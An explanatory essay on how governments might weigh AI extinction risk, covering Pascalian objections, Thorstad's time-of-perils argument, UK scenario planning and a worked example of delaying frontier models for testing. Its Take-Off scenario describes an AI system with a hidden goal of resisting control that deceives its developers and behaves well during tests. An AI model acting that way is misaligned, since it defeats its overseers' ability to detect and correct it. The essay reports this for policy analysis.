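The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI, which count extinction as the loss of all future lives as well as present ones. This reasoning is a poor guide to policy because the loss is so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would outweigh every other problem.

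The comparison doesn't apply to a 1% or 5% risk, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The $100,000 calculation also doesn't depend on future people or infinities. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes. They also think democratic governments cannot use the argument from future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

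Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would mean spending many times more on prevention and considering drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They object to the 1% figure because nobody has good grounds for it, not because acting on a 1% risk would be Pascalian.

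A better version of the comparison uses the amount by which an action changes the risk. A government might face a 5% risk but have no policy that lowers it by more than one chance in 100,000. That reduction is small, but it is about as large as the one Chevalier credits to asteroid defence, which few people call a Pascalian mistake. A donor whose gift changes the risk by one chance in a trillion is much closer to Pascal's position.

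Decisions depend on how much an action would change the risk, and an overall probability of doom doesn't show that. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because, as Christiano also noted, companies will do some safety work anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". One reader asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The rule is a good way to find measures that everyone can support, but choosing policies by it gives the same results as assuming that the risk is zero. It rules out any measure with drawbacks whose only benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, even if that risk is 10%.

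### When the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning but argues, in *High risk, low reward*, that a high risk of extinction can make prevention less valuable. Suppose every century of human existence is worth the same and carries a 20% chance of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting this one (1 divided by 0.2). Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, so it is worth 10% of five centuries, or half a century.

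If the risk is 2% in every century, surviving this century gives an expected future of 50 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, and 1% of 50 centuries is again half a century. Halving a higher risk saves more lives now, but a higher risk in every century also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

| Risk of extinction | Value of surviving this century | Value of halving this century's risk | Value of cutting it by one percentage point |
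|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 5 centuries | 0.5 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
| 2% in every century | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% this century, 0.1% in each later one | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The last column shows that a pessimist who expects a 20% risk in every century should value a one-point reduction only a tenth as much as someone who expects 2%. Thorstad finds that this gap widens if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If their value grows steadily, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only half a century when it is 20%.

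The best reply, shown in the third row, is that the danger may be high now but soon fall to almost nothing. Surviving this century would then open up a very long future, and halving the risk would be worth 200 times as much as it is when the danger continues. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he suggested that arguments for it that don't appeal to AI are too weak. That leaves arguments that do, such as Bostrom's suggestion that superintelligent planning could make later extinction much less likely. Anyone who relies on them has to believe that AI is extremely dangerous this century and will protect humanity extremely well after that.

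Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than, for example, fighting poverty. Half a century of human existence is still an enormous benefit. His argument hardly affects the $100,000 sum, because a 40-year-old today loses the same 40 years of life whether or not the 23rd century is dangerous.

### Planning without probabilities

Governments can also prepare for extremes without estimating how likely they are. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for civil servants to test their policies against. The office first built such scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. It chose five important uncertainties and defined two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. It then removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied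 and informative.

The new edition keeps the method but rewrites the scenarios and treats job losses and AI use as separate uncertainties, for a total of six. Each gets a score from 1 to 5 for its state in 2030.

| Scenario | AI capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
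| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than today's. In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI automates AI research, and the best systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. The leading system has a hidden goal of resisting human control. It deceives its developers, so each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. Officials dismiss the warnings because of an arms race between the United States and China. By 2030 the system runs critical systems, and people approve its recommendations without fully understanding them. The narrative stops before the outcome is known, but the outlook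 to 2040 includes an existential threat.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios because it says that estimating them was outside the scope of the work. It also says that calculation cannot resolve "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes. Probabilities would also be awkward to assign because the scenarios overlap and one can turn into another, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing in response, so they are a poor forecast of what would happen if the government acted on them.

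In a stress test, officials ask what would help or hinder a policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change today for the policy to keep working. They then look for actions that are useful in several scenarios. A related exercise adds unexpected shocks. For example, safety checks agreed between governments and AI companies might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use.

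The Department of Health and Social Care has already adapted the scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended these further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether they were credible. This made officials consider a future they might have dismissed as too unlikely. But dropping both slow-progress scenarios amounts to a judgement about which futures matter most, and outsiders will find that judgement harder to challenge without probabilities.

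### One policy, three methods

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies hold back their most capable models for a year of outside testing. In this invented example, the delay costs the average person $3,000 in lost growth and removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone alive today. The results below are expected values, with each life valued at $10 million.

| Risk without the delay | Risk removed | Worth to each person | Decision |
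|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | $50,000 | Delay |
| 1% | 0.1 | $10,000 | Delay |
| 0.3% | 0.03 | $3,000 | Either |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | $1,000 | Don't delay |

An official here only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.3%, not estimate it precisely. But lost medical progress could reverse the decision. If the delay also postponed treatments that would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, it would add half a percentage point to the average person's risk of death. That increase is five times the reduction from the delay if the risk from AI is 1%, and equal to it if the risk is 5%.

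Thorstad's argument matters only if the government also counts future generations. The delay adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future if the risk is 1% in every century, and a whole century if the risk falls to 0.1% after this century.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the risk alone can't justify the delay, however large it is. The testing would need other benefits worth $3,000 a person, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks. The rule leads to cheaper measures that are useful whatever the risk, like legal protection for safety researchers.

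The stress test reveals the rule's weaknesses. In Slow Burn, the delay does little harm but also prevents little. In Open Frontier, developers abroad may ignore the rule, and people can download their models, which are almost as good as the best. The rule works best in Augmented Growth, where allies already share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, and a British government would have little power over them.

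The delay is most needed in Take-Off, but it fails there. The leading system behaves well during tests, so a year of testing finds nothing, and a country that waits alone may fall behind in an arms race. Officials who saw this might seek an international agreement first, fund research into tests that a deceptive system can't pass, or make sure that hospitals and power stations can run without AI.

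The stress test can't show whether any of this is worth $3,000 a person, but it does cast doubt on the expected-value calculation's assumption that the delay removes a tenth of the risk. If most of the danger comes from futures like Take-Off, where the delay fails, it can't remove that much. If it removes only a hundredth, then at a risk of 1% the delay is worth $1,000 a person instead of $10,000, and it fails the expected-value test too.
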